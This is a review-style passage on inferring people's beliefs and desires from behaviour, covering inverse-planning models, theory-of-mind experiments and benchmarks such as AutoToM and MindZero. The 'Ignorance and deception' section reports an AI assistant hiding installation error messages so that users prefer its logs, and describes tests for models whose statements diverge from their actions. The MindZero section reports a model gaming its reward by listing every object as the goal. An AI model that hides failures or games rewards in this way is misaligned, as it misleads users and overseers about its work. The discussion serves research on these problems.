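The discussion so far has assumed that people choose sensibly given their beliefs and desires, apart from random slips. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It models a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behavior and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the person's behavior perfectly and has to infer both from it.

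Any reward function can fit a person's observed behavior, because one can always invent a planner that turns that reward function into the behavior. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a superb player who wants to lose. Most people would reject the second explanation as needlessly complicated, and Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a general preference for simplicity justifies rejecting it. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function.

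Running the planner on the reward function produces the behavior, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum, because a program can build each of them from the behavior with a few extra instructions:

- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- The person wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing, and is perfectly rational.
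- The person wants to avoid exactly what they are doing, and always picks the worst option.

A realistic pair takes much more information to describe. The description would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favors the absurd pairs. It also doesn't help distinguish a realistic pair from one in which the person has the opposite desires and always acts against them, because reversing both halves takes almost no extra code.

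Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the absurd pairs and the mirror image, assuming a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that every realistic pair is more complex, and support this by pointing to how much people disagree about what is rational. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

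The argument only partly applies to beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann place false beliefs inside the planner, so an observer who knows nothing about the planner knows nothing about the beliefs either. The three absurd pairs require no beliefs about consequences, so an observer who preferred the simplest explanation would conclude that the person has none. But the mirror image can leave beliefs unchanged. In that version, the man with the laundry still expects rain, but he wants wet laundry and always defeats his own purpose.

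Beliefs also depend on what a person perceives, which an observer can often find out. If the man has just read a forecast of rain, he probably expects rain. This inference relies on an assumption about how people reason that behavior alone cannot prove, but the assumption is modest and works for most people. There is no comparable rule for working out what someone wants, so the argument is a more serious obstacle to inferring desires than to inferring beliefs when the observer knows what the person has perceived.

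### The limit on passive records

A much shorter proof applies to systems that read about a person without asking them questions. In *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, Alpay and Alpay (October 2026) consider language models that draw on someone's diaries and messages. Suppose that two possible worlds would produce exactly the same distribution of records, but the person prefers a different action in each. The model then gives each answer with the same probability in both worlds. If it names the first action with probability *q*, it is right with probability *q* in the first world and at most 1 − *q* in the second. These probabilities add up to at most one, so the model is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds. The same proof holds for a longer record of the same kind.

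In Alpay and Alpay's example, a person is deciding whether to join a church, decline, or postpone the decision. The two worlds contain the same messages and reported feelings, and differ only in a preference about commitment that the person has not yet expressed. The proof also works for an unexpressed belief. If there are ten such worlds, each with a different correct answer, the model is right at most a tenth of the time in at least one of them.

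The limit applies to the worst case. A system can do much better on average by naming the most common belief among people with a given record, but it will then be wrong about everyone who believes something else, and those people may need correction most. The proof requires the two worlds to be indistinguishable, and Alpay and Alpay do not estimate how often this happens with real diaries. They present the result as a restricted version of Armstrong and Mindermann's. A reliable statement from the person, an experiment, or a good reason to exclude one of the worlds removes the limit.

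### What restores identifiability

An observer who knows what someone wants can often infer their beliefs from their choices. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an agent trying to cure a patient with one of two treatments. A hidden factor determines which one works. Researchers vary the probability that the factor is present and note when the agent switches treatments. Suppose the first treatment works only with the factor, the second works only without it, and the agent switches at a probability of 0.4. The treatments must look equally good to the agent at that point, so it must think the first is 1.5 times as effective as the second when each is used under the right conditions. The method suits sport because players want to win, and Rawat and Rust cite a study that applies it to tennis servers.

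An observer who is wrong about what a person wants will infer the wrong beliefs. If the observer assumes that wet laundry would be a loss of 5 for the woman, as it would be for the man, the observer will conclude that she thinks the chance of rain is 80 percent. Her behavior will fit this conclusion perfectly, so it will not reveal the mistake.

Economists more often make the opposite assumption, known as rational expectations, that people's beliefs match the real frequencies of events. The observer can then estimate the beliefs from data about the world, which removes 300 of the 321 unknowns in the earlier example. If the observer also knows the discount rate and the reward for one action in every state, the 20 choice probabilities are just enough to determine the 20 remaining rewards. This approach is useful for studying what people want, but it can't reveal what they know because it assumes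 their beliefs are accurate.

When a person's beliefs are false, a model that assumes rational expectations mistakes the effects of those beliefs for unusual preferences. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel choices, a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints as well as preferences if the model leaves out part of the traveler's situation. For instance, a driver who has never heard of a shortcut would appear to dislike it. Allowing for small errors in belief also widens the range of possible conclusions. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the agent's beliefs about the observed patients to be off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the possible disadvantage of treatment 1 for the new patients grew from 40 points to 55, and its possible advantage grew from 80 to 88.

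Watching the person in several environments can replace some of these assumptions. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to determine rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them. For example, an observer could watch the neighbors on a day when it is already raining. Both are then certain of rain, so for a given β the observer can infer from their choices how much each minds wet laundry, and use that to work out what they believe on cloudy days. Bellot and colleagues prove that if agents have correct beliefs in several environments, the range of their possible choices in a new one becomes narrower.

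The method fails if the person's desires change between environments, or if the person doesn't notice that the environment has changed. If the man has not looked outside, the observer will conclude from his inaction that he doesn't mind wet laundry. The method also cannot distinguish a person from Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror-image person, who behaves exactly like the original in every environment.

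The observer can also ask questions designed to separate goals from beliefs. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) studies people who compare short clips of a robot meant to reach a treasure quickly. In one clip, the robot takes one step left, toward the edge of a grid. In the other, it takes two steps toward the treasure. Someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer the first clip. If the grid does not wrap around and the observer assumes the person knows this, the observer will infer that the person highly values the left edge itself.

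Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip by the rewards in it plus the value that the person expects to follow from the robot's final position. They estimate the two parts separately. Two clips that end in the same place have the same expected future, so a choice between them depends only on the rewards along the way. They can then treat a high expected value at the left edge as an expectation rather than a goal.

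They prove that this recovers the person's goals even when the person's beliefs are false, under two assumptions. A reward function must be able to express the person's preferences between complete futures, and the person must judge every clip using one consistent picture of what happens next. If people imagine the future differently depending on which clips they are comparing, the guarantee fails. Even when it holds, the method recovers how well the person expects things to go from each position, but not the reason, such as a belief that the grid wraps around or that there is a second treasure just off the edge.

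Deliberate probing reveals more about beliefs. The simplest probe for the two neighbors is a bet. The observer offers each neighbor a choice between 10 if it rains and a fixed sum, and raises the sum until the neighbor prefers it. The man switches at 8 and the woman at 2, however much they mind wet laundry. This assumes that they value money in proportion to its amount and that the offer doesn't make them wonder what the observer knows about the weather.

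Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a general result of this kind for AI agents. Their algorithm gives the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two ways, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The agent's choice shows which way it treats as more likely to succeed. By combining many such choices, the algorithm estimates the probability *P* that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

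√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here *n* is the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. For *P* = 0.5 and an optimal agent (δ = 0), reducing the error to 0.1 takes sequences of 51 subgoals, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 201. An optimal agent that pursues only immediate outcomes reveals nothing about these probabilities.

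The theorem recovers how the world really works, because an agent could not succeed so reliably without knowing that. To recover what the agent *believes*, including false beliefs, Richens and colleagues assume that it acts consistently with its own model of the world, rather than that it succeeds. The same algorithm then returns that model. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the original version worked well on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The method is harder to apply to people, who will not work through hundreds of 51-part goals and would learn from the questions if they did. If they plan inconsistently, the algorithm will return beliefs that they do not hold.

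### Ignorance and deception

Someone who doesn't know about a problem behaves much like someone who doesn't mind it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who compares two logs from an AI assistant that installs software. Both installations contain an error, but the assistant has hidden one of the error messages. The user prefers the log without an error message because it may mean that everything worked. A system that assumes the user saw everything infers that the user doesn't mind that kind of error, and learns to hide more of them.

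Knowing exactly what a user believes helps an observer but is not always enough. Suppose a clean log leaves the user thinking that success and a hidden failure are equally likely. The user's choices then depend only on the average value of the two outcomes. That average is 2 for a user who values success at 10 and failure at −6, and also for one who values success at 4 and failure at 0. The first user cares a great deal about failure and the second doesn't, but they make the same choices as long as the log never shows which outcome occurred. Showing them the hidden error would let the observer tell them apart. Lang and colleagues prove that an observer who knows the user's beliefs can recover everything needed to act well in some situations, but that in others the remaining ambiguity allows arbitrarily bad decisions.

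All these methods become less reliable when people act to influence what the observer infers, a case Baker and colleagues exclude from their model. A thief who knows where the safe is can wander around like a visitor who does not. If the imitation is perfect, the two produce the same record, and Alpay and Alpay's limit applies. Countermeasures in gaze tests also rely on imitating someone who lacks the knowledge.

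Asking people doesn't solve this problem, because they can lie. Checking their answers against the facts doesn't reliably show whether they are honest either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which is about AI systems, defines an honest agent as one that only gives the answer it considers most likely. By this definition, an honest person with a false belief gives a wrong answer, and a liar with a false belief may give a right one.

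A better test compares what people say with what they do. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) develops one for language models, and its logic applies equally to people. If someone's stated probabilities guide their choices, then across the occasions when they state the same probability, the truth should not help predict their choices. Consider a card player who always says that the next card is equally likely to be red or black, but who bets on red mainly when the next card is red. He knows more than he admits. This conclusion holds whatever he wants from the game, as long as the cards affect his choices only through his beliefs. The observer needs to see many rounds and know the true color in each. The player can still pass the test by betting at random, but then he gives up the money his knowledge could have won.

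## Experiments that score models against human observers

Psychologists usually test inverse-planning models by showing the same behavior to a model and to human observers, then comparing their conclusions.

### The food-truck experiments

In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues showed animations of the hungry student to 17 volunteers at MIT and excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. The animations marked the area the student could see at each step. After each animation, participants rated how much he liked each truck on a seven-point scale. They also rated how strongly he had believed, before setting out, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

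Baker and colleagues varied which trucks were present, the shape of the building, the starting point and the path, which gave 78 workable scenarios. They excluded five that did not fit the assumption that the student acts rationally and analyzed the other 73. The excluded share is small, but the reported correlations cover only behavior that fits that assumption, and a system observing real people cannot exclude the rest.

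They compared the full model with three simpler ones. In one, the student always knows where the trucks are, and in another, walking takes him no effort. The third was a motion heuristic that left out mental states and predicted the ratings from whether the student moved toward or away from each truck.

The second experiment tested whether people can work out what a searcher must have seen. Baker and colleagues recruited 200 people online and lost 24 of them to a server error. Participants knew the searcher's preferences and saw a picture of his path, but they could not see the three carts, so 24 worlds were possible. For each of 19 paths, they rated the six possible arrangements of the carts from 0 to 10.

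The table gives each model's correlation with the average human rating. Baker and colleagues fitted each model to a random part of the scenarios, tested it on the rest, and took the median over 100,000 such splits.

| Model | Desires (experiment 1) | Initial beliefs (experiment 1) | Cart locations (experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
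| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model that cannot represent a false belief cannot explain why someone would walk toward a truck that isn't there, so its failure on beliefs is unsurprising. The failure of the model that ignores the effort of walking is more informative, because a detour is evidence of what the student expected to find only if it took him effort.

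The motion heuristic matched the full model on beliefs, so the first experiment alone does not show that people infer beliefs by thinking about plans. But the heuristic's predictions fell mostly into two clusters, while the human ratings were spread more evenly. The heuristic also needed ten weights fitted to the ratings, and 48 new ones for the carts. The full model used the same principles for the carts and did much better than the heuristic there, which is stronger evidence for the full model than the first experiment.

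The correlation of 0.91 for desires mostly reflects differences between seven broad types of scenario, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. People's ratings of desires hardly varied among the scenarios within a type. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for the 73 individual scenarios added almost nothing (a partial correlation of 0.07). Ratings of beliefs did depend on details of the layout, and the model captured some of that finer variation (a partial correlation of 0.28).

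The experiment with the carts required longer chains of reasoning. When the searcher looked at two spots and turned away from both, people and the model concluded, before he reached the third, that those spots probably held his two least preferred carts. When he went north, west, east and back west, people and the model were less certain, because several arrangements of open and closed carts could explain so many reversals.

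### Sentences about belief

People usually describe beliefs in words rather than on a scale for each possible state of the world. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used the game of doors, keys and gems, with some of the keys hidden in boxes. They asked 100 people to watch a player and rate sentences such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1." Their model's scores correlated at 0.92 with the average ratings across 18 scenarios. The correlation was 0.04 for a comparison model based on the assumption that the player would head straight for a gem, ignoring the need for keys. For simplicity, the player always knew where the keys were, so the study could not include false beliefs.

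Later that year, in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024), Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allowed the player to be ignorant or mistaken. Their model, LaBToM, evaluates a sentence in three steps:

1. A language model translates the sentence into a logical formula about the probability that the player assigns to something. "Might" requires a probability of at least 0.2, "likely" 0.7, "believes" 0.75 and "certain" 0.95. "Knows" means that the player believes something and it is true.
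2. An inverse-planning program infers the player's goal, the player's beliefs and the contents of the boxes together.
3. The model compares how probable the player's actions are if the sentence is true with how probable they are if it is false.

With φ for the sentence and *a* for the actions, the score is:

P(a | φ) / ( P(a | φ) + P(a | not φ) )

A score of 0.5 means the actions are no evidence either way. For example, when the woman looking for her keys walked to the shelf, the observer considered three possible values for her probability that the keys were there: 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. "She believes the keys are on the shelf" is true only for 0.9. The walk has a probability of 0.95 in that case and 0.14 on average in the other two, so the sentence scores 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.14), or about 0.87. "She thinks the keys might be on the shelf" is true for both 0.5 and 0.9 and scores 0.99.

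To get natural sentences, Ying and colleagues asked 42 people to watch the player and write down what the player believed at the beginning and at the end. They kept 469 sentences. Two new groups, of 94 and 104 people, then rated a selection of these from 20 scenarios, with five sentences per scenario for each time point. Three of each five fit the scenario, and two were implausible.

| Model | All sentences | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
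|---|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| LaBToM without planning for keys | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| LaBToM without false beliefs | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

LaBToM's overall correlation rose to 0.81 with hand-checked translations, so some of its errors came from mistranslating sentences rather than from its inferences about the player.

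The figures for the two language models are the best that Ying and colleagues obtained, and the models had considerable help. GPT-4o received an image, a written account of the player's moves in relation to the boxes and doors, and people's ratings of the four other sentences for the same scenario. With only the image and a plain list of moves, its correlation was 0.28. Both language models did worse on initial beliefs, which an observer has to infer from the player's later actions.

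In a second test, which did not use the ratings, Ying and colleagues had each model score the 469 sentences, both in the scenario a person had written each one for and in scenarios with the same map but different moves. For sentences about current beliefs, LaBToM's average score fell from 0.78 in the original scenarios to 0.48 in the others. GPT-4o's fell only from 0.80 to 0.62, so its scores depended less on the player's moves.

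LaBToM did worst on sentences about what the player initially knew, with a correlation of 0.31 even when the translations were hand-checked. In one scenario, the player walks confidently past two boxes toward the third. LaBToM rates it quite possible that the player knows what is inside, because step 1 counts a confident belief that turns out to be true as knowledge. People were more inclined to say that the player did not know, apparently because the player had never looked inside. This fits the stricter definition of knowledge that Phillips and colleagues defend. People also called a player "unsure" who seemed fairly confident about one box, which suggests that they adjust the meaning of such words to the situation.

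The model matches people better when its scoring formula ignores how many arrangements of the keys make a sentence true, although an accurate observer would take this into account. "There is a red key in box 1 or box 2" is true in more arrangements than "There is a red key in box 1." If all arrangements are equally likely, the first sentence should get a higher probability before the observer sees any moves. People seem to start every sentence at even odds instead. When Ying and colleagues gave the arrangements equal odds in their first study, the model's correlation with people's judgments fell from 0.92 to 0.86.

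### Models that build themselves

Researchers had to write the rules of each of these games into the model by hand. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) automated this step. In its system, LIRAS, a language model reads the instructions given to human participants and writes a small program that describes the environment and the agent. A vision model then converts the images to symbols, square by square, and an extended version of Sequential Inverse Plan Search does the inference.

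LIRAS was tested on the 78 food-truck scenarios, a similar task about an astronaut crossing difficult terrain, and new variants of the key game. Some variants used the same mazes with different written rules, such as needing two keys for each door, so the same moves could mean different things. LIRAS, built on the fairly small model Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched human ratings better than GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, or Gemini 2.0 Flash alone, whose ratings in several cases correlated negatively with people's.

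In another comparison, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the same programs but answered the questions itself, without the inference engine, and did significantly worse. So a language model at the time could describe the situation well enough but was worse at working out what followed from it. Much stronger models have since replaced all of those in the comparison, so the results are a poor guide to what language models can do now.

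### What people saw and the traces they leave

When people don't choose an object they couldn't see, that doesn't mean they dislike it. *Modeling Surprise in a Physically Grounded Joint Inference* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people and models allow for this. In the study's videos, an animated agent first chooses between two objects, sometimes when it can see only one of them. Later it sees both and either repeats its choice or switches. The researchers asked 84 people how surprising they found each of 48 videos of the later choice.

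People were less surprised when the agent switched objects if it had known about only one object the first time. A model that jointly inferred what the agent preferred, knew and had seen showed the same pattern, and its surprise scores correlated with people's at 0.85. A neural network trained on 360 similar examples reached a correlation of 0.38, and rated the repeated choice as *more* surprising than the switch in 42 percent of the pairs. The 0.85 correlation mainly reflects the difference between types of video. The model gave nearly the same result for every pair in which the agent had known about both objects, because of how Chen and colleagues standardized the scores.

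An observer can also infer what someone knew after that person has left. In *The Signature of All Things*, Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger showed 35 children aged four to six pictures of dressers with different drawers open. The children had to match a picture to a person who had known exactly where an object was, known roughly where it was, known nothing about where it was, remembered partway through the search, or only been playing. They could do this without having seen anyone search.

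In *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger model this ability as a reconstruction of the missing actions. With *m* for the mental state and *t* for the trace, the calculation can be written as:

P(m | t) ∝ P(m) × Σ P(t | a) × P(a | m)

The model sums over every sequence of actions *a* that could have left the trace. It fitted people's judgments and did better than a model that linked visible cues directly to mental states.

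Suppose a dresser has five drawers and one is open. Someone who knew where the object was would open only that drawer. Someone with no idea would find it on the first try one time in five. If searchers leave open every drawer they try, and the two kinds of searcher are equally common, the chance that this searcher knew is 1 / (1 + 0.2), or 83 percent. But if half of the ignorant searchers close each empty drawer before trying the next, ignorant searchers as a group leave a single open drawer 60 percent of the time, and the chance drops to about 63 percent. An observer who sees only the drawers afterward therefore has to make assumptions about people's habits as well as their plans.

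### False beliefs and temptation

The models so far treat any departure from good planning as a random slip. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) added a systematic bias, hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward *d* days away by 1 + *kd*. With *k* = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person would rather take $100 now. But they would prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, and would change their mind when the 30th day arrived.

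In their example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut store and goes in. She is *naive* because she did not foresee that the donuts would tempt her at close range. Beth has the same preferences but is *sophisticated*, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store. A model that assumes consistent preferences must treat both paths as random error.

False beliefs offer a competing explanation. Alice also passed up a closer donut store, and may not have known it was open. Beth's longer route leads past a noodle shop that is closed, and she may have been heading there. Evans and colleagues therefore inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together, and compared the results with human judgments in three experiments:

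- They told 120 people that the walker knew which places were open and usually preferred the café. Participants rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's path, and avoiding it as the best explanation of Beth's.
- Another 71 people had no such information and wrote their own explanations. They mostly mentioned false beliefs or a preference for a particular store, and mentioned temptation less often. The model and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations for each path.
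- A third group of 50 people saw someone choose donuts twice and the café once. The model gave a 59 percent probability that the person really preferred the café, and 54 percent of participants thought so.

The last result only weakly supports the model. The margin of error was 7 points, so the participants may have been evenly split. The second experiment is more useful for an assistant because it shows how strongly the explanation depends on what the observer assumes the person knows. Telling Alice about the closer store helps her if she didn't know about it, but makes things worse if she was trying to avoid donuts.

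Evans and colleagues chose which biases to include in their model, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that someone has to make this choice. Human agreement with the model shows that people recognize the chosen biases in others.

### Whether observers are right

Agreement with observers does not show that a model is right about the person it watches. Ying, Truong and colleagues state that such tasks have no "ground-truth" answer.

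The first study of belief sentences is a partial exception, because its player always knew where the keys were, so a sentence about the player's beliefs was correct exactly when it was true of the boxes. Ying and colleagues included an all-knowing observer as a baseline, and its answers correlated with the human ratings at only 0.64. Part of the gap was unavoidable, since participants had to judge before the player had revealed everything. Still, the gap shows that a model can match observers very closely and differ from the truth. If the model correlates with people at 0.92 and people correlate with the truth at 0.64, the model's own correlation with the truth can be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.89.

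Baker and colleagues suggest that walking to food by an efficient route is such an old and familiar problem that people may plan it well and accurately expect others to do the same. If so, inferences from simple movement would be true as well as humanlike. Their study used an animated student, so it could not test this, but experimenters could test it with a real student by controlling what he knew about the trucks.

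In 2016, Evans and colleagues called for alternatives to human judgment as the standard, and simulation is one option. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), Doering, Malladi and colleagues simulated pedestrians, each with fixed preferences among 24 destinations and a list of those it believed were closed. All the destinations were open, so every such belief was false. A neural network trained to infer the preferences and beliefs from the pedestrians' paths predicted their destinations better than networks trained without preference and belief labels. When Doering and colleagues edited the network's inference so that a pedestrian believed a place was closed, the network generally became less likely to predict a visit there.

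The researchers started with simulation because records of real behavior contain no labels for what people believe. Without labels, nobody can tell whether a network has inferred a belief or only learned a pattern that tends to accompany one. Their network detects a false belief largely from the fact that a pedestrian has stopped visiting a favorite place. A real customer might stop going to a café because she thinks it has closed or because she is tired of it. Simulated pedestrians never tire of a place, so success in simulation does not show that the network could distinguish these two reasons.

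## Benchmarks of language and multimodal models

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with agreed answers. Most theory-of-mind benchmarks use fictional or simulated people, so the correct answers come from the script, as in the Sally-Anne test.

### Stories, videos, paths and requests

*AutoToM* gives an example from the story benchmark BigToM. Kavya, a florist, sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey nibbles the petals without her knowledge, and she starts arranging a bouquet with the roses. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh or damaged, and the right answer is fresh. ToMi uses short stories like the one about Sally. Hi-ToM has questions about beliefs about beliefs, such as where Anne thinks Sally will look.

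Multimodal models accept images or video as well as text. The benchmark MMToM-QA combines video and text about a person looking for something in a simulated apartment. In one example, Mary leaves the bedroom and walks toward the kitchen, and the model is asked whether she thinks there is a dish bowl in the kitchen, assuming she has been trying to get one. The model has to infer her belief from her movement, whereas Kavya's story states that she doesn't know about the monkey.

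In other tests, the system sees only a path across a map and must work out where the walker is going. In the newest kind, the system receives a request for help based on a mistake and is scored on whether it solves the real problem.

### Early scores and altered stories

In early research, large language models often matched or exceeded people at interpreting the mental states of characters in stories, but failed when researchers made simple changes to the tests, according to Sohail, Zhong and colleagues in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026). Ullman reported such failures in *Large language models fail on trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks* (2023).

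Suppose the story is changed slightly so that Anne's box is made of glass. Sally can see the marble when she returns, so she will look in the box. A system that has only learned how such stories usually end will still answer "basket". Critics concluded that the high scores could reflect shortcuts of this kind. But failures are ambiguous too, as Bloom and German argued about children, because a model may track Sally's beliefs correctly but overlook that glass is transparent.

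Some shortcuts depend on single words. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tracks how models' answers change during training. It found that Olmo 2 13B, the model whose results looked most like real mentalizing, suddenly became less accurate late in training on some of the easiest passages. In these passages, the character knows everything the reader knows, so the facts alone are enough to answer correctly. The model apparently relied too much on verbs such as "thinks", which don't indicate whether a belief is true.

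Researchers also wrote harder stories. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a test on which GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored slightly above chance. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Newer models could still give a right answer without tracking the character's belief.

### AutoToM: a new model for each question

AutoToM tries to make the reasoning explicit. It uses a language model to set up a Bayesian inverse-planning problem for each question, and works as follows:

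1. The language model extracts the observable facts from the story or video transcript, meaning the states, actions and remarks, and puts them on a timeline.
2. It proposes the fewest mental variables that might answer the question, such as a belief and an observation, and considers only the last moment on the timeline.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each variable. AutoToM discards the implausible ones.
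4. It estimates each probability that the calculation needs, such as how likely Kavya is to start the bouquet if she believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM combines these estimates by Bayes' rule.
5. If the result is too uncertain, AutoToM adds the variable that helps most. If no variable helps enough, it adds an earlier moment and repeats the process.

To decide when to stop, AutoToM gives each set of variables *M* a score:

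U = −H − α|M|

H is the entropy of the answer, which measures uncertainty. It is 0 when the answer is certain and 0.693 when two options are equally likely. |M| is the number of mental variables, and α is a small penalty for each one. In Kavya's case, the first attempt leaves out her actions and gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Its score is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693, so AutoToM adds her goal and her action. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to start with roses she believes are damaged.

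AutoToM's score rises with the probability it assigns to an answer, whether or not the answer is right. With a penalty of 0.04, an answer passes the threshold once its probability reaches about 64 percent. If the language model's estimates of how people act are badly wrong, AutoToM can assign a high probability to the wrong answer and stop searching for missing variables.

*AutoToM* compares its method with language models that answer directly and with SimToM, a prompt that tells the model to take the character's perspective. SimToM and AutoToM both used GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

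| Method | ToMi | BigToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Hi-ToM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77 | 82 | 44 | 64 | 50 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 72 | 86 | 51 | 62 | 58 | 66 |
| SimToM | 80 | 78 | 51 | 48 | 71 | 65 |
| AutoToM | 88 | 87 | 76 | 81 | 73 | 81 |
| AutoToM, variables chosen by researchers | 89 | 87 | 80 | 84 | 74 | 83 |

The scores in the last two rows are close, so choosing the variables automatically reduced accuracy only slightly. Specialized programs did better on some benchmarks. SymbolicToM, which tracks characters' beliefs in a graph, scored 99 percent on ToMi, but it can't be used on the video benchmarks. Including every moment on the timeline made AutoToM slower and less accurate, because irrelevant events interfered with its inferences.

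### MindZero: learning without labeled minds

AutoToM needs many calls to a language model for each question, which is too slow for an assistant that must keep up with a moving person. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small model to answer in one pass. Such a model would usually be trained on behavior labeled with the correct mental states, but nobody has those labels for real people, so *MindZero* trains it on behavior alone.

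During training, the model watches part of an episode, lists several hypotheses about the person's mental state and gives each a probability *q*. A separate evaluator estimates how probable the person's actions *a* would be under each hypothesis *m*, and how plausible the hypothesis was to begin with. The model's reward is:

R = Σ q × ln( P(a | m) × P(m) ) − Σ q × ln q

The first sum favors plausible hypotheses that explain the actions. The second part is the entropy of the model's answer, and it makes the model less likely to put all its probability on one hypothesis too soon.

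Suppose that a person is equally likely to be setting the table or loading the dishwasher, and then picks up a plate. If that action has a probability of 0.6 when setting the table and 0.2 when loading the dishwasher, Bayes' rule gives a 75 percent chance that the person is setting the table. The model receives a reward of −0.92 for answering 75 percent, compared with −1.06 for 50 percent and −1.20 for 100 percent. The training therefore pushes the model toward the Bayesian answer without showing it the person's true goal.

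However, MindZero's inferences about people can only be as accurate as its evaluator, which is a planning program in the grid world and the language model Qwen3-235B in the household tasks. The evaluator supplies the assumptions about human behavior that Armstrong and Mindermann argued cannot come from observation.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the model can exploit a reward that counts only how well a hypothesis explains the actions. It can include every object in the apartment in the person's goal, so that whatever the person picks up seems to fit. Checking the plausibility of each goal prevents this.

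MindZero was tested on answering questions and on helping. In a grid world, a simulated person wants to put two of eight objects next to each other, and the system has to infer which two. The household questions come from MMToM-QA. In the helping tasks, a simulated helper acts on the inferred goal. The speedup is the time the person needs alone divided by the time needed with help, minus one.

| System | Grid-world questions, % correct | Household questions, % correct | Grid-world speedup, % | Household speedup, % |
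|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen3 model (4B), untrained | 37.7 | 42.8 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Same model with MindZero | 95.0 | 72.7 | 23.0 | 19.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7 | 65.0 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 50.7 | 73.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0 | 67.2 | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.7 | 60.8 | not tested | not tested |
| AutoToM with Gemini 3 Flash | 47.0 | 80.2 | not tested | not tested |

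A somewhat larger model trained with MindZero reached a speedup of 24.5 percent in the grid world, which shortens a task of 100 steps to about 80. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave no help there because their guesses about the goal kept changing, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked anything up. Keeping several hypotheses open was also important for MindZero, whose speedup in the household task fell from 19.1 to 10.3 percent when it could name only one goal at a time.

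The comparison favors MindZero in at least two ways. It trained on 1,000 grid-world episodes from the same simulator that produced the 20 test episodes, while the large models had no training on the task. Its instructions for the helping task also included the rule that the person always fetches the nearer object first, which the other models' instructions left out. The grid-world results therefore show that a small model can learn the habits of one kind of simulated person very well, but not that it understands people better than Gemini does.

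The household results are more balanced. Zhang and colleagues also tested that task with 12 students, who controlled the main character. The untrained model made them 2.6 percent faster, MindZero 19.7 percent and Gemini 3 Flash 23.4 percent. The difference between MindZero and Gemini 3 Flash was not statistically significant, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a real difference. The experimenters had assigned the tasks, so they knew what each student was trying to do.

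Each question in the two question columns has two options, so guessing scores 50 percent. A system that could answer only 47 percent of the questions and guessed the rest would score 73.5 percent. GPT-5.2 scored at chance in the grid world, and the small untrained models scored below chance, so something in the questions biased those models toward the wrong option.

Multiple-choice questions also make inference easier by listing the hypotheses, and an assistant in a real home has no such list. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right option in 68 percent of the grid-world questions, but it gave no speedup as a helper, where it had to find the right pair among 28 at every step.

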